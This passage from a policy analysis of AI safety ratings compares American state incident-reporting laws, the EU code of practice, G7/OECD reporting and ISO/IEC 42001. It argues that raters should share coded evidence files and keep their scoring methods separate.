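Other information will stay with the authorities. New York and Illinois will require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Both states exempt these summaries, and reports of serious incidents, from their public-records laws. The public will get yearly incident reports, but these won't name companies, so raters won't be able to use them to compare companies. The reports start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's should begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

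This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it. But it means raters will face the same difficulty with American companies as with Chinese ones. Reviewers may soon need a briefing on New York law so they don't assume a report is missing when it is legally confidential.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident differ between states. A developer has 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, so a report filed on the fifth day would be on time in California but late in the other two. An indicator for prompt reporting should therefore use the number of days taken to report, not whether the company met its legal deadline.

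The laws could also change. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that how California implements SB 53 will matter for AI governance well beyond the state. Raters can use the documents these laws produce, but it would be risky to build an index that depends on every provision surviving.

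### Europe, the G7 and ISO

The EU's code of practice is more specific than the American laws about what counts as a good test. Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations of their models, including open-ended testing. The tests should measure what they are supposed to measure, apply to conditions outside the laboratory and give the same results when repeated. A rater with the evidence could score the quality of the testing, not just whether it happened. But the companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, which has no general duty to publish them, so the public sees less than it does in the American states.

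Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU, including Chinese and American ones, have to comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which they could face fines. A signature shows how a company chose to demonstrate compliance, so raters shouldn't treat a missing one as proof that the company does less. Stelling and colleagues observe that some of their indicators resemble provisions in the code and suggest matching the two more closely. The Future of Life Institute has already matched some of its indicators to the code and the three state laws, but it gives reviewers the results only as background.

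The G7 reporting framework is more open. Companies answer common questions about safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. In September 2025 the OECD released a comparison of the answers, which shows that they can serve as shared evidence. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for whether a company submitted a report, but the contents would be more useful. The scheme is voluntary, so careful companies are more likely to take part, and nobody audits the answers. Chinese companies may also see little reason to join, because the scheme started with the G7 and China isn't a member.

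ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the six that clearly covers the developer, the bank and the mining company in the example. It is an international standard for managing AI, with requirements including assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. An outside body can audit a company and certify that it meets the standard. Readers normally see the certificate but not the audit report, and the certificate may cover only one product or part of the business. The standard covers how a company manages AI but doesn't set a level of safety for the result. It could support a yes-or-no indicator for many industries if raters checked what each certificate covered.

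### One method, or shared evidence

A common method would let readers compare companies without first learning how each index works. Companies could answer one questionnaire instead of several, which would help those that now decline because they lack the staff. Companies would also find it harder to advertise whichever rating was most favorable to them.

As with ESG ratings, the main danger is that raters would all settle on one method too early. If they had all adopted the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, they would now be using a list of indicators that its own team has largely rewritten. One team can revise its list in a few months, but a group of organisations that all had to agree would probably take longer and change less.

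With one method, companies would also have more reason to write their policies for the score, because better wording would improve the only score that anyone looked at. At present, a company that perfects the wording of its policy gains little in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and nothing on a benchmark that measures how its models behave.

If raters had to agree, they would also tend to drop the subjects they disagree on. Military use is a likely example. The Future of Life Institute now grades it, but New York and Illinois exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and other raters might reasonably leave military use out. They could also drop data workers' pay. Readers learn more from seeing these disagreements about what matters than from a compromise that hides them.

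It would be better to share evidence and definitions and keep the scores separate. Raters could maintain one public file for each company, with dated copies of its policies, the original wording of translated passages and the version of each model that somebody tested. In place of a blank or a zero, each entry could have one of five codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes | A document or test shows that the company does this |
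| No | The company says that it doesn't |
| Not found | The researchers searched and found nothing |
| Confidential | The law sends this information to a regulator |
| Not applicable | The company has no such model or activity |

Each rater would then decide how to score each code. A company that says it has no risk thresholds would be coded "no", and one rater could give it credit for the admission while another gave it none. A Chinese algorithm filing and a summary of internal risks that a developer sends to New York would both be coded "confidential". The bank would be coded "not applicable" for protecting model weights. Readers could see from the codes how much of a low score came from missing evidence.

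Shared definitions would be harder, but the state laws offer a start. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Raters could use this definition to check whether two companies' thresholds refer to harm on the same scale. It wouldn't suit every subject. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate incidents, none would qualify, even though the total is above 50. Ranking Digital Rights would need other definitions for censorship and privacy.

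A mistake in a shared evidence file would affect every rating that used it. Having two people code each entry separately would catch some mistakes, and letting companies and outsiders submit corrections would catch others. Raters should also recheck the entries that count most in their own scores. Somebody would have to pay for all this, and companies could still decline to answer questions.

Even so, shared evidence seems clearly better than one method, and raters could start with the few companies that several of them already cover.
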